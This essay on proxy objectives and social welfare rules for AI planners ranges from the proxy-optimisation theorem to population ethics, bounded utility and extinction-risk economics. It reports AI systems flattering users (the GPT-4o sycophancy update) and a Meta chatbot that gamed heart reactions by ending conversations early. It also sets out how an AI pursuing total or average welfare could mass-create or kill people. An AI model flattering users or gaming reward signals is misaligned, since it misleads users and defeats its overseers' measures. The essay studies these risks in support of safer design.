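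In one model of this problem, a list of attributes describes the world, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A shared resource limit prevents the attributes from all rising together, and none can fall below its own minimum. The person gives an AI system a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The system then changes the world step by step, so that the proxy either reaches the highest value the resource limit permits or grows without bound.

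Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and neither can fall below zero.

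| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, utility rises with the proxy, from 16 to its highest possible value of 20. The proxy then keeps rising while utility falls below 16. Someone who checked only the first half of the run would conclude that the proxy was good.

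Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles down anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could give up a little more of that attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This need not be a disaster, and in the table it costs only 1.9 units of utility. Their main theorem identifies when it is one. It has two conditions:

- For every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
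- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the system eventually lowers utility to u or below. This holds for any u, provided the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough, and for any continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes. The first condition is also necessary for such a guarantee. That condition typically holds when each further increase in any attribute adds less value or takes more resources, so that a trade that was worthwhile at first eventually does more harm than good.

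Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a single person and leave combining many people's preferences to later work. But their mathematics also works if each attribute is the welfare of a different household. Suppose the planner's register for the lake lists only four of the five households. To maximise the measured total, the planner gives those four 12.5 tonnes each and the fifth nothing. If welfare is simply tonnes of fish, the true total is still 50. This fits the theorem, because its first condition fails when an extra tonne is worth the same however much a household already has. If welfare is the square root of tonnes, the true total falls from 15.8 under equal shares to 14.1. It could fall much further if starvation counted as strongly negative. Future generations are an obvious example of a missing household, because nobody can survey them.

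One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to forbid the system to change any attribute that the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy values the included attributes correctly. This is difficult because designers must protect a large set of attributes that they haven't listed and may not know about.

The other remedy is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing against a system that may destroy omitted attributes for a negligible gain in the proxy, and the only safe response to such a system is to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient system, which reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for improving the proxy. The person should then base the proxy on the attributes that would add most to utility per unit of resources in the current state. In the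 recommender example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, so the designers' proxy was right for a while. When all four attributes reach 5, they are equally worth improving, and the person should stop. The system must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

Combining the remedies works better still. If the proxy always contains the attribute most worth improving and the one least worth improving, and everything else stays fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. The proof requires that an extra unit of an attribute never becomes more valuable as the attribute increases, and that resources never become easier to convert. It also requires a person who knows, at every step, how much each attribute is worth, which is largely the knowledge that was missing in the first place.

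### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 a proxy of this kind affected ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it had become sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them when it should have corrected them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

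The update had introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI blames this signal only in part. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removes the ratings but keeps the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed remains unknown.

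Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in A/B tests, which compare versions by measures such as ratings and usage. Those users seemed to like it. But if people generally enjoy being agreed with, they share the same error, and pooling the approval of a hundred times as many users would have favoured the update even more clearly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt "slightly off", but the company launched it anyway because users' reactions were positive. It later called that decision wrong. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy at the time, and it promised to add one and to let qualitative concerns block a launch.

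The rollback resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, in which people watch the results and correct the proxy. It worked within days because the change was easy to notice and OpenAI still had the old model. Rolling back a planner that had emptied the lake would not bring back the fish.

### Training on pooled reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. At Meta, they trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart (a "Love Reaction"). Users did so for only about one answer in 1,000. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts.

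They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and compared them on at least a million live prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users had often given hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The system exploited this by closing conversations early, sometimes saying goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Safety scores also fell. These changes occurred despite a KL penalty and two other objectives that worked against them.

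The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to about 128. The 16% fall is in a score from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' preferences, so it is also a proxy. Still, the experiment shows how little a high correlation guarantees. The correlation of 0.95 showed that the reward model could predict hearts, but not that hearts track welfare or would continue to do so once the chatbot was trained to collect them.

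Han and colleagues' chatbot exploited a habit of the people giving the hearts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that such a tendency survives in the reward model even with unlimited data. If raters on balance prefer agreement with a user's false belief to correction, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly rewards agreement. (Aouad and colleagues, discussed earlier, show that the usual fitting method can misrepresent users' preferences. Here the trouble remains when the method represents them exactly.)

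Optimisation then amplifies the raters' mild preference for agreement. Suppose they choose an answer that agrees with a false claim over one that corrects it 62% of the time, which in the usual model of such choices corresponds to a difference of 0.5 in reward. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β), where β measures how strongly training optimises for the reward (the β used above was a penalty and had the opposite effect). If the original chatbot agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, the trained one will agree 29% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 4 and 97% at β = 10.

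Shapira and colleagues tested how common the bias is by using public reward models to score answers to many questions on which the user was wrong. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. When the researchers optimised harder, by picking the best-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, where the correcting answers scored higher.

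The bias also depends on who is asked. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three large collections of human preferences. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
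|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was mostly mild, and it was often strongest where the user was right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured validation of bad moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the opposite. Adding more visitors would not have corrected the Chatbot Arena preference, but changing who judges, or what they are asked to judge, might.

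Some evidence suggests that preferences are not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with three to eight billion parameters. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Earlier findings conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one study found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's models of that kind.

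Yang and colleagues studied fixed sets of preference data, not a stream of ratings from live users, so their result does not rule out harm from the signal that OpenAI added. It does affect what a correction can achieve. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreeing with false claims, which is the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. The penalty needs a detector of such agreement, which is itself a proxy that training can exploit. And if a model is already sycophantic before its developers collect any preferences, even a perfect detector would only stop it from becoming more so.

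## Totals without an upper limit: population size and small probabilities

Total welfare has no upper limit, even when a planner measures everyone's welfare correctly. The planner can raise it by creating more people who each live less well, or by risking everything on a small chance of an enormous gain.

### More people, each living less well

Ten billion people at welfare level 80 have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion, so a planner that maximises total welfare would choose the trillion. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), although Henry Sidgwick had noticed it decades earlier. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021) gives the general form, which is that for any population of people who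 live very well, there is a larger population with a higher total in which everyone's welfare is positive but very low.

The zero point matters when population size can vary, unlike in a sum over a fixed population. Level 0 has to mark a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a small mistake in placing it can reverse the ranking. If the trillion lives at level 1 belonged at −1, their total would be −1,000 billion.

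Several philosophers, including Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the repugnant conclusion and argue that its repugnance is an illusion. Arrhenius and colleagues answer that ranking populations by total welfare also implies something worse. Ten billion people in agony at −80 and two trillion at level 1 have a total welfare of 1,200 billion, so this population ranks above the ten billion at level 80, whose total is 800 billion.

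### What other population rules do

Under the average rule, the planner maximises welfare per person, which is 80 in one population and 1 in the other. Under a critical-level rule, it subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 2, each life at level 1 counts as −1, so no number of such lives can outweigh the people at 80.

Variable-value rules are a compromise between total and average welfare. Thomas Hurka proposed one in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng another in 1989. In Ng's version, the planner multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly, so an extra person adds less to the score of a larger population. Suppose the function is 10N/(N + 10), where N is the population in billions. The ten billion people at level 80 score 5 × 80 = 400. The function never reaches 10, so the people at level 1 score less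 than 10, however many there are.

These rules can differ widely in the lake example. Suppose the planner decides how many households will settle there and shares the sustainable 50 tonnes a month equally among them. A household that gets x tonnes has welfare √x − 1, so its life is worth living only if it gets more than 1 tonne. In the scores below, N is the number of households and w is the welfare of each.

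| Rule | Score | Households chosen | Tonnes each | Welfare each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × w | 13 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Critical level of 0.5 | N × (w − 0.5) | 6 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Variable value | 10N/(N + 10) × w | 4 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | w | 1 | 50 | 6.1 |

The planner that maximises the total stops at 13 households, well before their lives become barely worth living, because each newcomer needs a tonne just to reach zero welfare. A limited resource can thus soften the repugnant conclusion. Adding newcomers raises the total only because each extra tonne benefits a household less than the one before. If welfare were x − 1, the total would be 50 − N, and this planner would also settle a single household.

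The alternatives also have problems. If 100 people have a welfare level of 90, adding 100 people at level 10, whose lives are worth living, lowers the average to 50. Adding ten people in torment at −50 lowers it only to about 77, so adding the ten is better under the average rule. Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. A planner with power over people who already exist could also raise the average by killing those below it.

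Critical-level rules lead to the sadistic conclusion too. With a critical level of 2, adding 1,000 people at level 1 lowers the total by 1,000 units, while adding ten people at −50 lowers it by only 520. A milder form of the repugnant conclusion also returns just above the critical level, where eight trillion people at 2.1 count for more than ten billion at 80. Raising the critical level makes that trade more acceptable, but then more lives worth living count as losses.

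Variable-value rules avoid the sadistic conclusion in this example when the population is small. If the figures of 100, 100 and 10 people above are in millions, the function gives a score of 9.8 for adding the people at level 10 and 8.4 for adding those in torment. If they are in billions, the scores are 476 and 708, so adding the people in torment ranks higher.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

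In 2000 Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations by welfare alone can meet all of the following conditions:

- *Dominance.* If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- *Addition.* If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still.
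- *Minimal non-extreme priority.* For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
- The ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion.
- The ranking avoids the sadistic conclusion.
- The ranking avoids the anti-egalitarian conclusion, that an unequal population can be better than a perfectly equal one of the same size with a higher total.

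The plain total meets every condition except avoiding the repugnant conclusion. The average, critical-level and variable-value rules avoid that conclusion but not the sadistic conclusion. Arrhenius has since proved similar theorems from weaker premises, so giving up one of these conditions doesn't solve the problem.

Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that policymakers may not need to solve the problem the theorem raises, because the theorem assumes that populations can be of any size, whereas any real policy affects a limited number of people. They prove that a rule can match total welfare up to some very large population size, level off above it, and avoid the repugnant conclusion. The same rule can also meet versions of the theorem's other conditions that apply only below that size.

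This works less well for a very powerful planner. Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge that the trade between numbers and quality can still be extreme below the limit. They use Nick Bostrom's estimate that a superintelligence could run 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives on the energy available in the universe. If a very good life is worth 100 barely good ones, the total is higher for 10⁵⁸ barely good lives than for just under 10⁵⁶ very good ones. Their observation that rival rules often lead to the same policy may be more useful for a planner that cannot create people on such a scale. For example, educating young women in poor countries could raise average welfare and, by slowing climate change, increase the number of good lives in the long run.

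### An AI that maximises the total, the average or the minimum

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare these goals for an AI that has taken over society's main decisions. Their general formula scores each moment as

N^ν × u((c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ)^(1/μ)),

where N is the number of people, cᵢ is what person i consumes, and u turns the combined consumption into utility. The AI discounts these scores, multiplies each by the probability that humanity is still alive, and adds them up over time. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets how much population size counts. The parameter μ, which is at most 1, sets aversion to inequality, and lower values mean more aversion.

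| Goal | μ | ν | What a sufficiently powerful AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1 | 1 | Create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living |
| Average welfare | 1 | 0 | Keep the population small, by birth control or even killing |
| Welfare of the worst-off | Towards −∞ | 0 | Redistribute until everyone consumes the same amount |

The last column is inferred from the formula because Growiec and Prettner did not simulate these cases. In the lake example, maximising the total led to a less extreme result because every household needed a tonne to reach zero. Growiec and Prettner's broader point still holds. People disagree about μ and ν, so any values the designers choose will be wrong by some people's standards, and a more powerful AI will make the consequences larger.

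The parameters also interact, because the bracket contains a sum. With μ = ½, the bracket equals 100 if one person consumes 100 units, but 400 if four people consume 25 each. A designer who sets ν to 0 so that population size won't matter therefore still rewards a larger population. Replacing the sum with an average would fix this.

### A gamble that doubles the total

Suppose an experimental feed would double everything the lake will ever yield with probability 0.6, and otherwise kill all the fish. The expected total is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it was, so a planner that maximises the expected total accepts the gamble. It accepts for the same reason each time the gamble is repeated. After ten rounds, the expected total is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times the original, but the chance that any fish survive is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The whole expected gain comes from the 0.6% of cases in which the fish survive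 and the total is 1,024 times the original.

A planner that maximises a bounded function of the total can refuse the gamble. Suppose a total of x has value x/(x + 1), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. At x = 1, keeping the current total is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so the planner declines.

A function that only grows more slowly as the total rises would not be enough. The square root of the total also rejects this gamble, but it has no upper limit, so a planner that maximises the expected square root will risk the lake on a one-in-a-million chance if the prize is more than a trillion times the lake's yield.

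Under the bounded rule, whoever chooses the unit, or equivalently the point at which the function flattens, decides which risks the planner takes. If the planner measures the same yield in a unit ten times larger, x is 0.1. Keeping the lake is then worth 0.091 and the gamble 0.1, so the planner gambles. It gambles again when x is 0.2 and refuses when x is 0.4.

A bound of this kind changes only choices under risk. Since x/(x + 1) rises whenever x does, a planner that is certain of the results still picks the plan with the highest total. It still empties the lake if it discounts the future heavily enough, and it prefers a trillion people at welfare level 1 to ten billion at level 80. The rival average and variable-value rules don't prevent reckless gambles either, because they limit how much value extra people can add but average welfare can still rise without limit.

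### The price of a bound

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of valuing gambles has an unwelcome feature. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

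Anyone who thinks every exchange is an improvement must either prefer the last ticket to the first or deny that "better than" is transitive (that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it ranks any chance of a large enough prize, however small, above any sure thing. They call it timid if it implies that a tiny loss of probability can outweigh any increase in the prize. So every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A planner that maximises expected value is timid if the value it assigns has an upper limit and reckless otherwise.

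If x years of life have the value x/(x + 1), the dying person makes three exchanges and stops at 1,000 years. A further 0.1% fall in probability would then reduce the expected value by more than any number of extra years could increase it.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity without using the devil. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone redesigns it to save 10,000 whenever it would have saved 1,000, except that in 1% of those cases it saves only 999. This seems clearly better. Repeating the change a thousand times gives a machine that saves an astronomical number of lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, the final machine must be better than the original. A timid theory has to reject at least one such series of changes.

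Bounding the utility function also doesn't stop unlikely possibilities from dominating the planner's choices. Suppose total welfare so far is almost certainly 1,000, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the records are false and the total is only 1. If the planner maximises the expected value of x/(x + 1), where x is total welfare, an extra unit of welfare in the bad case counts about 170 times as much as one in the good case, even after allowing for the bad case's low probability. A designer might want the planner to pay some attention to the unlikely case in which the total is low, but is unlikely to want it to almost ignore what is probably true.

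Instead of using a bound, a planner could ignore sufficiently small probabilities, but any outcome can be described in enough detail to make its probability tiny, so this rule could exclude every outcome. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider ignoring only the extreme tails of the range of results, except to break ties. Near the cut-off, an imperceptible difference in probability then matters more than any difference in the prize.

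### The case for leaving value unbounded

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that these problems are worse than recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. It opens with a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into positronium, an exotic form of matter, with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Maximising expected total welfare favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

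Wilkinson responds to those who find this absurd by arguing that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. Wilkinson adds that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either let rankings change when all the values are multiplied by the same number, as happens with x/(x + 1) when the unit changes, or let a minute difference in probability outweigh any difference in value. Such changes in ranking might make sense for money or apples, which become less useful the more one has, but Wilkinson finds them incoherent for moral value itself.

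Recklessness has serious problems of its own. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Every outcome is finite, but the expected value is infinite. A planner with unbounded value would therefore give up any prize it had just won from the gamble for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given a few weak assumptions, every reckless theory faces a similar gamble and must then break at least one very plausible principle of choice. They also show that a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good.

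This matters more for an AI planner than in a philosophical discussion. The planner's probabilities come from a world model, and nobody can check by experience whether an event has a chance of one in 10²⁰ or one in 10⁴⁰. Anyone who could persuade the planner to assign a tiny probability to an astronomical reward would control its choices. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) gives an example in which an unarmed mugger obtains a wallet by promising an enormous return.

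Wilkinson's view of what is valuable may be correct and still be the wrong objective for a machine. A designer can believe that every additional good life matters equally and still put a bound into the system's objective, because the system's estimates are unreliable where the bound has most effect. The bound then leads to a loss of real value only when an enormous gain is actually available, and people can consider such a case themselves, provided the system leaves them able to.

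### Lives elsewhere and in the past

A different objection, which bears directly on design, is that under a bound the right choice at the lake can depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the planner faces the gamble at x = 1 again, but another 9 units of welfare are safe in distant places. Keeping the lake gives a total of 10, worth 0.909. The gamble gives 11 with probability 0.6 and 9 otherwise, worth 0.910 on average. The planner now accepts a 40% risk of destroying the lake, although nothing about the lake has changed.

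Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection with lives in other galaxies. Wilkinson uses ancient Egypt, echoing Parfit's argument that nobody should have to study the welfare of the pharaohs' subjects before deciding whom to help today. The planner's choices depend, strangely, on lives it cannot affect because, far from the origin, the bounded curve is almost straight over the range that the planner can affect, so it behaves like a plain sum there and the caution disappears.

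Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas found a similar effect for population rules in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Suppose a very large background population of size M, which nobody can affect, has average welfare b. Adding n people with welfare levels wᵢ changes the overall average by Σ(wᵢ − b)/(M + n). When M is much larger than n, ranking options by average welfare is nearly the same as ranking them by the sum of wᵢ − b, which is a critical-level rule with the critical level at b. Variable-value rules behave the same way once the background is large enough.

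If a quadrillion background lives averaged 0.5, perhaps because they included animals, adding two trillion people at level 1 would raise the average more than adding ten billion at level 80. The average rule would then favour the larger population, which is a version of the repugnant conclusion. This result depends on who counts and on b, which nobody knows.

A designer can avoid most of this by counting only the welfare that the system's own actions can change. Beckstead and Thomas note objections to this idea as a theory of value, but as an engineering choice it at least keeps distant galaxies out of the calculation. The designer still has to decide when to restart the count. If x includes all the fish caught since the planner began work, the background total keeps growing, and after enough good years the planner will accept the gamble.

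### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Economists have used bounded and unbounded utility to ask how much risk of human extinction faster growth from AI would justify. Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a society that can use AI for as long as it likes. In his simplest example, each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should continue as long as

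growth rate / risk > u(c) / (c × u′(c)),

where the right-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at 6, so with a ratio of 10 the society begins by using AI.

If utility is the logarithm of consumption (c), which has no upper limit, the value of a year of life reaches 10 only after 40 years. By then consumption has risen about 55-fold, and the society has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If utility is instead bounded, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 (so that utility is a constant minus 1/c), people should stop taking the risk after about four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%. As they grow richer, further consumption adds less and less to their utility, while they have more to lose from extinction.

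Jones also finds that people should accept far more risk if AI would lengthen lives. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so a bound on utility from consumption gives little protection against a gamble on longevity.

Growiec and Prettner consider a single gamble in which an AI takeover either causes immediate extinction or raises annual growth from 1.75% to as much as 40%. The table gives the highest probability of extinction that a planner would accept for 30% growth, with a discount rate of 3%. The last column gives this probability recalculated using Jones's value for a year of life, which is six years' consumption.

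| Risk aversion | Is utility bounded? | Growiec and Prettner | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | No | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | Yes | 0.001% | 8% |

The top row describes recklessness in an economic model. With risk aversion of 0.7, 30% growth makes discounted welfare infinite, so any chance of such growth outweighs everything else.

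The columns differ so much because Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people already consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which utility is zero. With risk aversion of 2, utility is already at 99.998% of its maximum, so growth can add almost nothing, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. A bound makes the planner more cautious in both columns, but how much more depends mainly on how close people already are to the bound.

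This planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction when it is more patient. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk rises from 34% at a discount rate of 5% to 69% at 1%, because the growth it hopes for lies in the future. But patience makes it more cautious about a takeover that brings fast growth now and certain extinction later. At a discount rate of 5%, it accepts the takeover if extinction is at least 30 years away, and at 1% only if it is at least 85 years away.

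These bounds apply to utility at each moment, and the total stays finite only because the planner discounts the future. Growiec and Prettner note that counting population size effectively lowers the discount rate by ν times the population growth rate. If ν is 1 and the population grows at least as fast as the planner discounts, the total over an endless future is again unlimited, even though each person's utility is bounded.

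## Giving less weight to gains for those who already have enough

A designer can make a planner less likely to sacrifice a few people by having it add up a concave function of each person's welfare, such as the square root, instead of the welfare itself. Because this function rises more and more slowly, each unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. This differs from the diminishing utility in the earlier lake examples. Here a household's fortieth tonne may add as much welfare as its first, but the designer has decided, as a prioritarian would, to count that welfare for less.

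### From the average to the minimum

Most objectives of this kind are power means. For N people with positive welfare levels x₁ to x_N, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define the power mean with parameter p as

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p).

When p = 1, the power mean of the population's welfare levels is the plain average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product of all N welfare levels. Maximising the geometric mean is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the welfare levels. As p falls towards −∞, the power mean becomes the lowest welfare level.

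In the earlier example, one household gets 3 units of welfare from each tonne of fish, and each of the other four gets 1. The planner has 50 tonnes to divide.

| p | What the planner maximises | Tonnes for the favoured household | Tonnes for each other household | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.8 | Sum of welfare to the power 0.8 | 47.6 | 0.6 | 145 |
| 0.5 | Sum of square roots | 21.4 | 7.1 | 93 |
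| 0 | Sum of logarithms | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| −1 | Minus the sum of 1/welfare | 6.3 | 10.9 | 63 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 3.8 | 11.5 | 58 |

With square roots, the planner gives the first household three times as much fish as each of the others, because at that point another tonne would raise the score equally wherever it went. With logarithms, it gives every household the same amount, because tripling the first household's welfare adds ln 3 to the score however the fish is divided.

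A concave objective may still offer little protection. At p = 0.8, the four ordinary households would be almost as certain to starve as under the plain sum. In Amartya Sen's example, a disability halves the welfare a person gets from any income, and giving that person extra income requires a more concave objective. If welfare is proportional to income or to its square root, taking logarithms of welfare gives this person the same income as everyone else, and only values of p below 0 give more.

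Strong curves can fail in emergencies. In the earlier storm example, 30 tonnes remain for five households that each need 10 tonnes to survive. If a starving household has zero welfare, every division leaves at least two households at zero, so the geometric mean and the minimum are always zero. Both rules therefore rank saving three households the same as saving none. The sum of square roots ranks saving three higher, and so does leximin, a refinement of the minimum that breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person, and then the next.

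### The Pigou-Dalton principle

The Pigou-Dalton principle is the standard test of whether a welfare function favours equality. In the strict form given in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one must raise the function's score, as long as the amount is less than half the gap between them. If Ann has 8 units and Bob has 2, moving 2 units from Ann to Bob must raise the score.

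The plain sum passes only a weak version of the test, because its score is 10 before and after. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls it "blind" to such transfers. The sum of square roots rises from 4.24 to 4.45. According to *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020), Anthony Atkinson showed in 1970 that a score that sums the same function of each person's income meets the principle exactly when that function is increasing and concave. Power means with p above 1 fail the test. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) points out that as p grows without limit, they approach a score that counts only the best-off person.

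The principle applies to transfers that leave total welfare unchanged, but transfers of fish often change the total. Each tonne taken from the favoured household removes 3 units of welfare and adds only 1 elsewhere. If two people have welfare levels h and l, where h is higher, maximising a power mean allows small transfers that lose up to (h/l)^(1−p) units for each unit gained. If one person is four times as well off as another, the planner will take up to 2 units from the better-off person to give 1 to the other under square roots, up to 4 under logarithms and up to 16 at p = −1. People can probably judge these exchange rates more easily than the parameter p.

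Two requirements also favour powers and logarithms over other concave curves. The first is that the ranking of two distributions must not depend on people whose welfare is the same in both. The second is that the ranking must not change when everyone's welfare is measured in a different unit, which rules out the bounded function x/(x + 1) from the previous section. Given some technical conditions, only rankings by a sum of powers or logarithms meet both requirements. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) adds the requirement that doubling everyone's welfare must double the score, which helps to single out the power means.

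### Curves and chance

When outcomes are uncertain, the planner can apply the curve to what each person receives in each possible outcome and then average the results, or it can average each person's rewards across outcomes first and then apply the curve. Kim and colleagues consider both methods and explain that researchers generally prefer the first when the result of a single run matters most, and the second when the system will repeat its policy many times and rewards accumulate.

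Suppose that each month the planner gives all 50 tonnes to one of the five households, chosen by lot. Each household gets 10 tonnes a month on average, so if the planner averages the catches before applying the curve, the lottery scores as well as equal shares. If it applies the curve to each month's actual catches, the lottery scores far worse, because four households go hungry every month. The second method seems better for food.

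This weighting conflicts with the ex-ante Pareto principle in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a coin toss gives every household either 25 units of welfare or 1, and the alternative gives every household 10 for certain. Households that care only about their expected welfare prefer the toss, which gives them 13 on average. But a planner that maximises the average square root of welfare compares 3 for the toss with 3.16 for the certain option, so it refuses a gamble that every household wants, a result that critics of the Pareto principle can accept.

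### An objective based on what people are able to do

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system that adds up people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, instead of their welfare. The system needs a world model, a list of possible goals and a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, including their mistakes. It doesn't try to find out what anyone wants.

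For each goal, the system estimates the probability that the person would attain it. It then adds the squares of these probabilities to get an effective number of goals. This number is 2 for someone who can choose between two certain outcomes. If the person can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, it is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is no better than having no choice. Squaring gives the system a reason to make people's options reliable.

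The person's power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of this number, so doubling the options adds one bit. Each person contributes −2^(−bits) to the score at that moment.

| Certain options | Bits | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 3 | −0.125 |
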